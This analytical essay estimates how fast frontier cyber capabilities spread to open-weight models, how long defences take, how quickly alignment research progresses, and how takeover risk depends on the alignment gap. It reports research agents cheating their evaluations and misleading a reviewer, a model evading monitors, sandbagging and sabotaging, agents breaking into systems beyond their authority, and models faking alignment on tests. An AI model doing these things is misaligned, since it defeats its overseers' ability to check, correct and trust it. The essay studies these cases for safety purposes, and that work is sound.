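Open-weight developers sometimes catch up faster than the highest of these rates would predict. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used to train GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the index. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and OpenAI may have used more computing power than it needed. Still, better algorithms are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

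Copying may partly explain how fast capabilities spread. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so avoid much of the original research. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3.

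Distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than its general scores suggested. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so anybody copying its models would collect few examples of that skill.

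If this explanation is right, companies can delay the spread of a dangerous skill by refusing to show it to the public, even while their models' other skills spread quickly. But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, which is the opposite of what selective copying would produce. A company can also build the missing skill by directly training its model on hacking tasks.

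### Checking one forecast

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, said other companies would release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months. That would put the first comparable release between October 2026 and October 2027.

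OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later. It became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the attack, "The Last Ones", in two of ten attempts, and by May had raised the count to three. If completing that attack is enough to count as similar, the lower end of Graham's range was far too late.

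By a stricter standard, GPT-5.5 didn't match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was about as good as the early version, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one in April. In UK AISI's tests, the stronger version completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

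On Epoch's combined cyber index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in AI's cyber abilities, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. As a rough estimate, if OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would match Mythos Preview around the start of August, four months after the announcement. Graham would then be wrong even on the stricter standard, though not by much. The 90 percent interval for Mythos Preview's lead alone is 3 to 13 months, so a match in October or later would be unsurprising.

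By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", and the best succeeded in six or seven out of ten attempts. Anthropic had released a stronger successor to Mythos Preview in June, so at least one of the four may be Anthropic's own.

Graham probably overestimated how long others would take to catch up. The same Axios article already reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. However, his forecast was about Anthropic's lead over its rivals, many of which also restrict dangerous uses. The adaptation buffer depends more on when a model with these abilities becomes available without such restrictions.

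Whether open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview also depends on the test. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts in July, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by the end of the month. The buffer lasted less than four months by this lowest standard, but it hadn't ended by the Chrome test, in which Kimi K3 never gained full control.

GLM-5.3 came closer. Epoch reported in October that its general cyber ability matched that of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. Counting back from October gives March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, but Z.ai had released the model before Epoch published the comparison, so the count should start earlier. GLM-5.3 therefore probably matches closed models from shortly before Mythos Preview. As of the end of November, no published test clearly shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview itself.

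A lag of six or seven months means that today's best open-weight models are as good as the best closed models were six or seven months ago. After a sudden jump at the frontier, open-weight models can take much longer than that to catch up. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open-weight models stay six or seven months behind it, they will match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after its release. That would give defenders until about May or June 2027.

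### How long it takes to fix software

Anthropic used the delay to give Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so they could secure their own code and widely used open-source software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined an initiative called Project Glasswing.

AI has made finding and fixing security flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and better ways of directing them. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks.

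The number of publicly recorded serious flaws has also jumped. Epoch AI found that the count across 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. More funding for the search may explain some of the increase, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

AI could still find software flaws faster than developers can fix them. Graham told Axios that Mythos Preview can find "tens of thousands" of flaws. If that means 20,000, a single team working at Mozilla's April pace would need almost four years to fix them all. Many teams share the work, but few volunteer projects have Mozilla's resources. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups would come to $200 for each of those 20,000 flaws.

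A fix also protects only the people who install it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after shipping the fix, largely to protect users who are slow to update. That delay alone can last for most of the time a frontier capability takes to reach an open-weight model.

Publishing a fix can help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Mozilla could reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner, but it can do little for users who don't install them.

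Hospitals and power companies are harder to protect than browser users. Their staff may have to test an update before installing it, or wait until they can safely switch a machine off, and some old equipment no longer gets updates at all. Even when a fix already exists, protecting these operators could plausibly take a year or more, and most of that time goes on work that a better AI model can't do for them.

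### Whether defenders can stay ahead

A common reply is that defenders get each new tool before attackers do. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claimed that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla had previously thought that eliminating every way of attacking its browser was unrealistic, and that the best it could do was make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. If AI removes flaws faster than programmers add them, attackers may eventually have none left to find.

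Some evidence supports this. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly checked their code with several AI tools before they got access to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Good programs may therefore reach a point where even a much stronger model finds little new. But the Firefox result shows how many flaws can remain in software that experts have spent decades trying to secure, and a later model might still find another flaw in curl.

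Toner accepts that defenders can sometimes use the newest AI to protect themselves against older AI, but she wouldn't rely on this alone. One of her readers pointed out that "automation isn't automatic". An organisation has to decide to use the tool, give it access to its systems and have somebody act on the results.

Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls his claim overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

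Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work in the middle of an attack. A company like that may end up safer after the transition, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect from the history of cybersecurity. A small hospital that gets the same model on the same day may be unable to use it.

Developers can give slower organisations more time by delaying the release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners examined the model. Two weeks is less than a tenth of a six-month lag. It may be enough for a software company to fix a few urgent problems, but it won't help an operator that needs a year. A longer delay would help more, but developers can't add one after release because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

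### How long biological defences take

There is no comparable measurement of how far open-weight models trail in biology. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AI now outperforms PhD-level experts at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions and at solving laboratory problems. The report puts the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Useful answers could spread that quickly, but an attacker would still need materials, equipment and skill, so the delay before an actual attack may be longer.

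Vaccines are the slowest to arrive because nobody can make one for a new pathogen until scientists identify it. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine 11 months later. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time between identifying a pathogen and having a vaccine to 100 days.

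Even 100 days would leave people unprotected at the start of an outbreak. Governments can use the buffer before an attack to build factories, prepare trials and fund vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. These preparations shorten the wait after an attack, but the total time needed for defence includes both the preparations and the wait.

Protective equipment doesn't have this problem. A good mask works against almost any airborne pathogen, so governments can buy masks before anybody knows what the threat will be. Six months might be enough to fill a stockpile if factories have spare capacity, but in 2020 everyone ordered at once and hospitals ran short for months. Getting a government to keep paying may be harder. The United States used much of its mask stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and still hadn't fully refilled it when COVID-19 arrived more than a decade later.

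Cleaning indoor air with better ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light also works against many pathogens at once, but doing it on a large scale takes years. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling infectious particles in indoor air in July 2023, over three years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. Building owners still need to install the equipment, and they often keep ventilation systems for 15 years or more. Portable air filters are quicker to set up, so a government with little time would probably start with those.

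| Defence | Time required | Possible within a six-month lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in a major browser | Hundreds in a month | Yes |
| Getting slow users to update | Several months | Only just |
| Updating hospitals and power grids | Plausibly a year or more | No |
| Stockpiling masks | Months, with spare factory capacity | Perhaps |
| Cleaning the air in most public buildings | Years | No |
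| Making a vaccine for a new pathogen | 11 months for COVID-19 | Can't start until the pathogen is known |

A government that treated the threat as an emergency could shorten these times by paying hospitals to replace old equipment or by installing air filters in every school, much as wartime governments have converted factories. Early forecasts would also help by letting defenders start sooner. If testers had predicted Mythos Preview's abilities a year in advance, an operator that needed 18 months could have finished around the time an open-weight model matched them.

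### When the next capability arrives too soon

A short gap can still leave people permanently exposed if new capabilities keep arriving. Suppose a much better hacking model appears every six months, and an open-weight model matches each one six months later. A hospital that needs a year from each model's release to defend itself is exposed to the open-weight version for six months. By the time it has finished, an open-weight version of the next model is available, so the hospital remains exposed.

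If the hospital needs 18 months to respond, it is always exposed to two generations of attack at once. If it responds within six months, the gaps disappear. Slower AI progress would also help, because if a new model came out every year and the hospital still took a year to respond, it would be exposed only half the time.

One improvement often protects against several generations of attack. A hospital that disconnects its most important machines from the internet doesn't have to start again whenever a better hacking model appears. The same is true of clean air and mask stockpiles, so it may be worth starting even defences that take years. They would be too late for the first capability that makes them necessary, but could be ready for later ones.

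## How fast alignment work has progressed

Every estimate of the alignment gap depends on an assumed rate of progress in alignment research. McAleese assumes that each year of work removes one percentage point of risk, while in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, about five years of ordinary progress happens in three months. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports both optimists and pessimists, but it doesn't settle the rate because researchers haven't agreed on what to measure.

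### Why there is no accepted measure

Progress in alignment is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, which testers can track by giving every new model the same problems and counting how many it solves. A model that recognises an alignment test can do well by pretending to be aligned, whereas it can't fake its way through a hard mathematics test. Even if the model isn't pretending, the test covers only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and nobody knows what share of the whole problem those are.

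Alignment results also go out of date when capabilities improve quickly, so researchers have to repeat some of their earlier safety work on new models. One of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that Claude Mythos Preview has no dangerous hidden goals is that earlier models, which were too weak to hide such goals reliably, showed no sign of them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step up in capability. Anthropic's attempts to train misaligned models on purpose also became less useful, because they used Claude Sonnet 4, which is much weaker than Mythos Preview.

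Better behaviour doesn't always mean lower risk, either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model was the best-aligned the company had trained "by essentially all available measures". Anthropic still rated the overall risk higher than for previous models, which were less capable and worked less independently. It assesses separately whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed, which amounts to

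risk = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If a new model attempts harm half as often as the last one but is three times as likely to get away with each attempt, the risk rises by half even though the model's behaviour has improved.

### What automated researchers achieved

The best evidence of speed comes from an experiment in which AI did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open-weight models. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

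For each fault, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results on a forum so they could build on one another's work. The agents weren't allowed to see the test questions or train the model on a stronger model's answers.

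The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Each fault had three to five tests. Chen and colleagues combined the scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

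The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten faults. Their top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on an extra test they didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of just over six hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so six hours of work by five agents cost about $120, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human researcher's time.

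The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test their ideas and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, which suggests they didn't need human direction for this kind of work.

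Other experiments had similar results. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) had already used an agent to reduce faults such as sycophancy and political bias. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents outperformed humans at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. These experiments used different tests, so they don't give a rate of improvement.

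In a smaller trial, which is the most relevant result for a takeoff, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the stronger model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

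That is impressively close for two and a half days' work. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten faults. The two models were also just two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about a quarter of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. During a takeoff, an AI might have to align a successor much further ahead of it.

### Known faults and hidden ones

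All of this depended on having a test for each fault. A hidden fault has no test, so the agents would have nothing to improve. Kokotajlo worries about models that behave well only to win their developers' trust, and such a model could start with a nearly perfect score.

Chen and colleagues found that when the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests of the same fault. Using several varied tests solved that problem, but a hidden fault may be unlike anything the tests cover. The researchers didn't check whether the fixes would last if a developer later trained the model heavily on other tasks.

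The speed of the work depended on short experiments. Five agents need 30 rounds to test 150 methods, which fits into 48 hours if each round takes about an hour and a half. But some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If each round took three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days, and cleverer agents could shorten that only by needing fewer rounds. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve "more slowly than capability".

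The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Monitoring caught all 39, and none became a reported result. The count can't include any cheating that monitoring missed, and these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

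### Looking inside the models

Interpretability might reveal faults that don't show up in behaviour. Anthropic wants to detect most problems in its models this way by 2027. Its main advance in 2026 was a way to find thoughts that a model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues compare these thoughts to the small part of human mental activity that people can describe and reason with deliberately (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the finding concerns a band of the model's middle layers.

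The technique is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, which measures how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

If the method works reliably, researchers could look for a plan that a model has formed but not written down. That would be very useful, but the method might miss faults in the rest of the model's processing. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with the human mind suggests that the rest could be most of the processing. A model might have a harmful tendency that it couldn't describe, just as people have biases they don't know about.

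Anthropic already uses interpretability when it assesses new models. For Mythos Preview, it studied what happened inside the model when it covered up wrongdoing, and looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested but didn't say so. But Anthropic says it had done a "limited" amount of this work on recent models, and it treats the results as reassurance in addition to its other evidence.

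It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its goal of detecting "most problems", because that requires knowing how many there are. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many an auditor finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

### Models that are harder to monitor

A model's written reasoning has been one of the easiest places to look for bad intentions, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that it was becoming less dependable for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but better able to control what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

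When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, so the danger may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

This makes it harder to interpret the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitors caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. The real gap in detection rates is probably much smaller, because Astra mostly evaded monitoring when told to. But a falling number of flags is weaker evidence of progress if the monitors are also catching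 a smaller share of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at controlling its reasoning and completing secret side tasks, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If models keep getting better at this, interpretability will have to improve just to replace what developers now learn by reading models' reasoning.

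Later in September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so the better results for GPT-6 Astra did not guarantee similar results for the next model. But the decision suggests that OpenAI's tests can still find problems before release.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic publishes ratings of the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that lead to serious harm. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated this risk as very low, but by September the rating had risen to low.

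| Model | Date in 2026 | Alignment risk | Behaviour in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Very low, but higher than for earlier models | Best so far |
| Opus 5 | July | Very low | Best so far on the automated audit |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Low | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |

The change followed several cases in which AI agents exceeded their authority, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Claude that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain, though it thinks its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low.

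If a steady rating for increasingly capable models suggests that safety work is keeping up with capabilities, then Anthropic's safety work roughly kept up until the summer. After that, the company became less sure that it had. But Anthropic was rating its own models, in words that could each cover a wide range of probabilities, and the ratings apply only to today's models. In April the company claimed "major progress on alignment" but warned that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced AI.

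Anthropic also said it would have to speed up its risk-reduction work to keep risk low, and that it had an achievable path to doing so. In another version of the same document, Anthropic claims an achievable path only to significant improvement on the failures it has already identified in Mythos Preview. The narrower claim fits the evidence from the automated researchers better, because they also worked only on known faults.

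### How much safety work fits into a takeoff

Today's rate of progress may matter less than how much AI can increase it. Suppose AI starts doing research 25 times as fast as people, and takeover-capable AI arrives four months later. If safety research gets the full speed-up, even this short takeoff would leave time for 100 months of safety work at today's pace, or more than eight years.

But some of the work may have to wait for people to check results or for experiments to finish. If that part can't go any faster, then

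overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that can't speed up + remaining share ÷ speed-up of the rest)

If a fifth of the work can't speed up and the rest goes 25 times faster, the overall gain is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 25), or about 4.3. About 17 months of work then gets done in the four months. However fast the AI becomes, the gain stays below five, so the four months always yield less than 20 months of work.

| Share that can't speed up | Overall speed-up | Work done in four months | Most that faster AI could achieve |
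|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 100 months | No limit |
| 5% | 11 | 45 months | 80 months |
| 20% | 4.3 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 1.9 | 8 months | 8 months |

If alignment needs five years of work at today's pace, speeding all of it up 25-fold would finish it in about ten weeks, well before takeover-capable AI arrives. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, it would take nearly 14 months, leaving an alignment gap of about ten months. If AI sped up the rest 100-fold instead of 25-fold, the gap would shrink by only about six weeks.

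People who expect the share to be small can point to a shortage of safety researchers. Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising directions than people to work on them. AI could also help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI.

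But there may be too much for people to check. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment would take one person about 40 working weeks. The researchers instead had AI review the methods and used test scores to choose the best. In more open-ended research, such as deciding whether a method will still work on superintelligence, there may be no trusted score.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research done by AIs could go wrong even if the AIs aren't sabotaging it. Some alignment questions are too vague for people to supervise the answers well, so AI researchers could make errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't. Adding more AI reviewers may not help if they all miss the same errors.

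Something similar has already happened in a much simpler task. Anthropic used AI agents to search transcripts for Claude's break-ins. The agents found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered the mistake while preparing files for METR. Deciding whether an alignment method is sound will usually be harder than searching transcripts, and outsiders may not happen to ask for the files that would reveal a mistake.

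A developer in a takeoff would therefore have to choose between slow checks by people and fast checks by AI, which might miss problems. Capability research also has to wait for experiments, and if it were delayed as much as alignment research, takeoff would last longer than four months and leave more time for safety. But capability researchers can usually tell from a test score whether a change has worked, so their work probably needs less human checking.

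Developers could do some of the slow work before takeoff begins, such as building and validating tests, training people to review AI research and starting the experiments that take months. If this cut the share of work that can't be sped up from 20 percent to 5 percent, they could do 45 months of safety work, instead of 17, during a four-month takeoff.

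## How much the total risk depends on the assumptions

Estimates of the alignment gap range from one month, in AI 2027, to about three decades, based on the figures in McAleese's essay. How much this disagreement matters depends on how quickly risk builds up during the gap. Nobody has measured that rate. An example with invented rates can show which assumptions change the total risk most, but its results are not a forecast.

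### One new actor at a time

Suppose one company has takeover-capable AI when the gap begins, and another actor gets it after each diffusion lag. Each has a hazard rate of 5 percent a year until reliable alignment arrives and ends the danger from all of them. With a six-month lag and a three-year gap, the first company has three years of exposure, the next has two and a half, and so on down to six months for the sixth. The total is 10.5 actor-years, so the risk is 1 − exp(−0.05 × 10.5), or 41 percent.

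| Alignment gap | Actor-years with a 6-month lag | Risk | Actor-years with a 2-year lag | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 7% | 1 | 5% |
| 3 years | 10.5 | 41% | 4 | 18% |
| 10 years | 105 | 99.5% | 30 | 78% |

A longer gap adds exposure in two ways, because the existing actors keep their dangerous AI for longer and new actors keep joining them. When the gap is a whole number of lags,

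actor-years = gap² ÷ (2 × lag) + gap ÷ 2

With a ten-year gap and a six-month lag, the squared term accounts for 100 of the 105 actor-years. Doubling the gap from three years to six raises exposure from 10.5 actor-years to 39, nearly four times as much. Risk rises almost in proportion to exposure while it is small, but it can't keep growing at that rate because it can't exceed 100 percent.

The assumption that new actors keep arriving at a steady rate is doubtful. It implies 20 actors after ten years, and takeover-capable AI may be too expensive for that many. If the number stops at five, the ten-year total falls to 45 actor-years and the risk to 89 percent. The measured lags of three to ten months are weak evidence for a steady rate because they come from models far less capable than a takeover would require. The number of actors could also jump if somebody published the weights of a takeover-capable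 model.

The total risk also depends on whether the danger comes from having the AI or from creating it, as in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* If each actor faced a 5 percent risk when it first switched on its AI and none afterwards, the 20 launches in a ten-year gap would carry a total risk of 64 percent, and the six launches in a three-year gap about 26 percent. Exposure would then grow in proportion to the length of the gap instead of its square.

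### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The example treats the 5 percent rate as known. Suppose instead that the rate is either 0.5 or 9.5 percent, with equal probability, and is the same for every actor because it depends on how hard alignment is. The average is still 5 percent, but over 105 actor-years the low rate gives a risk of 41 percent and the high rate almost 100 percent, so the overall risk is about 70 percent instead of 99.5.

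The risk falls because the actors' risks are no longer independent. If alignment turns out to be easy, it is easy for all 20 actors, and there is a good chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. If each actor instead had a separate 50 percent chance of being dangerous, about ten of the 20 would be dangerous and the total risk would still be about 99 percent. The real situation is probably between these two cases, because companies train their models in similar ways and so may share the same faults, but some are more careless than others.

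This uncertainty has little effect on the risk for short gaps. It lowers the risk from 41 to 34 percent for a three-year gap, and by only a fraction of a percentage point for a one-year gap.

Under shared uncertainty, time without a catastrophe is also evidence that the low rate is correct. After three such years, the probability that it is correct rises from 50 to 72 percent, so later years look less dangerous than they did at the start. This reasoning works only if the AI stays much the same, because three safe years with one generation of models are weak evidence about a much more capable one.

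A more serious problem is that the gap and the hazard rate probably rise together. If alignment is hard, people will need longer to solve it, and each unaligned system will be more dangerous in the meantime. The effect can be illustrated with two equally likely cases, both with a six-month lag. In the easy case, the gap is one year and the hazard rate is 0.5 percent, so the risk is under 1 percent. In the hard case, the gap is ten years and the rate is 9.5 percent, so catastrophe is almost certain. The overall risk is therefore about 50 percent. Averaging the inputs first, to a gap of five and a half years and a rate of 5 percent, would give 81 percent.

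The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds a similar mistake in a well-known estimate of the value of biosecurity. The calculation multiplies separate estimates of the number of biological catastrophes and the number of future lives at stake, although a future with more catastrophes has fewer lives in it. Thorstad says the two should have been modelled together. The same applies to the length and hazard rate of an alignment gap when calculating the risk from it.

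### Hazard rates that change during the gap

Partial progress in safety research probably makes each actor's AI less dangerous even before the research fully succeeds, but a constant hazard rate does not account for this. If the rate starts at 5 percent and halves every two years, the risk of a ten-year gap with a six-month lag falls from 99.5 percent to about 55 percent. If it halves every year, the risk is about 22 percent. In that case, a longer gap adds little risk after the first few years, since a three-year gap already carries a risk of 15 percent.

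A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post about Thorstad's work, expects danger to fall because people will spend more on staying alive as they get richer, until further safety costs more than it is worth. This is a reasonable prediction for a single careful society. But a company in a race pays the whole cost of its safety work, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it will tend to stop spending on safety too early.

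The rate could also rise, because companies would keep making their models more capable during the gap. If it doubled every two years, a three-year gap would carry a risk of about 65 percent instead of 41 percent. In Gan's scenario the danger rises even faster. So whether a long gap gets safer or more dangerous over time depends on whether alignment improves faster than capabilities.

### Warnings, and a leader who stops the others

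The example also assumes that people carry on as before until a catastrophe happens, but a serious but survivable incident might warn them first. Suppose there are nine such incidents for every catastrophe, and governments shut down all the dangerous AI after the first event of either kind. That event has a one in ten chance of being a catastrophe, so the total risk can't exceed 10 percent, however long the gap lasts.

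That result depends heavily on how governments respond to warnings. The risk in a ten-year gap is about 18 percent if only half of the warnings lead to a full shutdown, and about 53 percent if one in ten does. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 led to pauses of a few weeks, which suggests that the typical response is much weaker than a full shutdown. An AI that hides its goals until it can win may also give fewer than the assumed nine warnings per catastrophe.

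A leader might instead prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI, as in Yudkowsky's pivotal act. If the leader succeeded immediately, a ten-year gap would involve ten actor-years instead of 105, and the risk would be 39 percent. If the leader took two years, three other actors would already have joined it, and the risk would be 48 percent even if the leader then stopped them.

Stopping the others could cause a catastrophe, such as a war or the leader losing control of the AI it used. In a three-year gap, an immediate attempt lowers the total risk only if it adds less than about a 31 percent chance of catastrophe. In a ten-year gap with a known hazard rate, even an attempt that was 99 percent likely to end in catastrophe would lower the total risk. But if the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 9.5 percent, the threshold falls to about 56 percent. A leader who was too confident that the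 gap was long and the hazard rate high could therefore wrongly conclude that a very dangerous attempt was justified.

An agreement is a less drastic way to hold the others back, though it may not last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of AI 2040, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. That is about 7 percent a year if the chance is constant.

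Suppose alignment needs ten years from the start of such a deal, and nobody has takeover-capable AI while the deal holds. Suppose also that one actor gets it as soon as the deal collapses, and another gets it every six months after that. The total risk is then about 35 percent, compared with 99.5 percent without a deal. The risk depends heavily on when the deal collapses. It is 97 percent if the deal collapses after two years, leaving an eight-year gap, and 22 percent if it collapses after eight years, leaving a two-year gap.

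This calculation is too pessimistic if some deals weaken rather than collapse, and too optimistic if a stockpile of chips speeds up the race after a collapse, as Davidson fears. It also leaves out secret projects. The same post gives a chance of around 20 percent that a secret project overtakes Plan A or comes close enough to force an end to the slowdown.

### The time needed implied by Lifland's figures

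So far the gap has been an input. People who compare plans start from the time available and must guess the time needed. Lifland's estimates for the AI 2040 plans, which Hamamoto reports, imply a guess of the time needed if we assume that only time matters, that finishing late always leads to a takeover, and that finishing in time always prevents one.

One simple belief comes fairly close to reproducing his figures. Suppose the time needed is between three months and 30 years, and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Needing three to six months is then as likely as needing one to two years, or ten to 20. If the time available is t years,

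chance of finishing in time = ln(t ÷ 0.25) ÷ ln(30 ÷ 0.25)

| Plan | Time available | Chance of finishing in time | Lifland's chance of no misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 year | 29% | 25% |
| C | 1.1 years | 31% | 40% |
| C+ | 1.5 years | 37% | 45% |
| B, cyberattacks | 2 years | 43% | 50% |
| B, physical attacks | 3 years | 52% | 50% |
| A | 6 years | 66% | 72% |

Someone with this belief would think there is a 50% chance that alignment takes less than about two years and nine months, and almost a 25% chance that it takes more than ten years. Such a wide spread may fairly describe how little anyone knows. It also means that each doubling of the time available adds 14 or 15 percentage points to the chance of success, so the second year adds as much as the third and fourth together.

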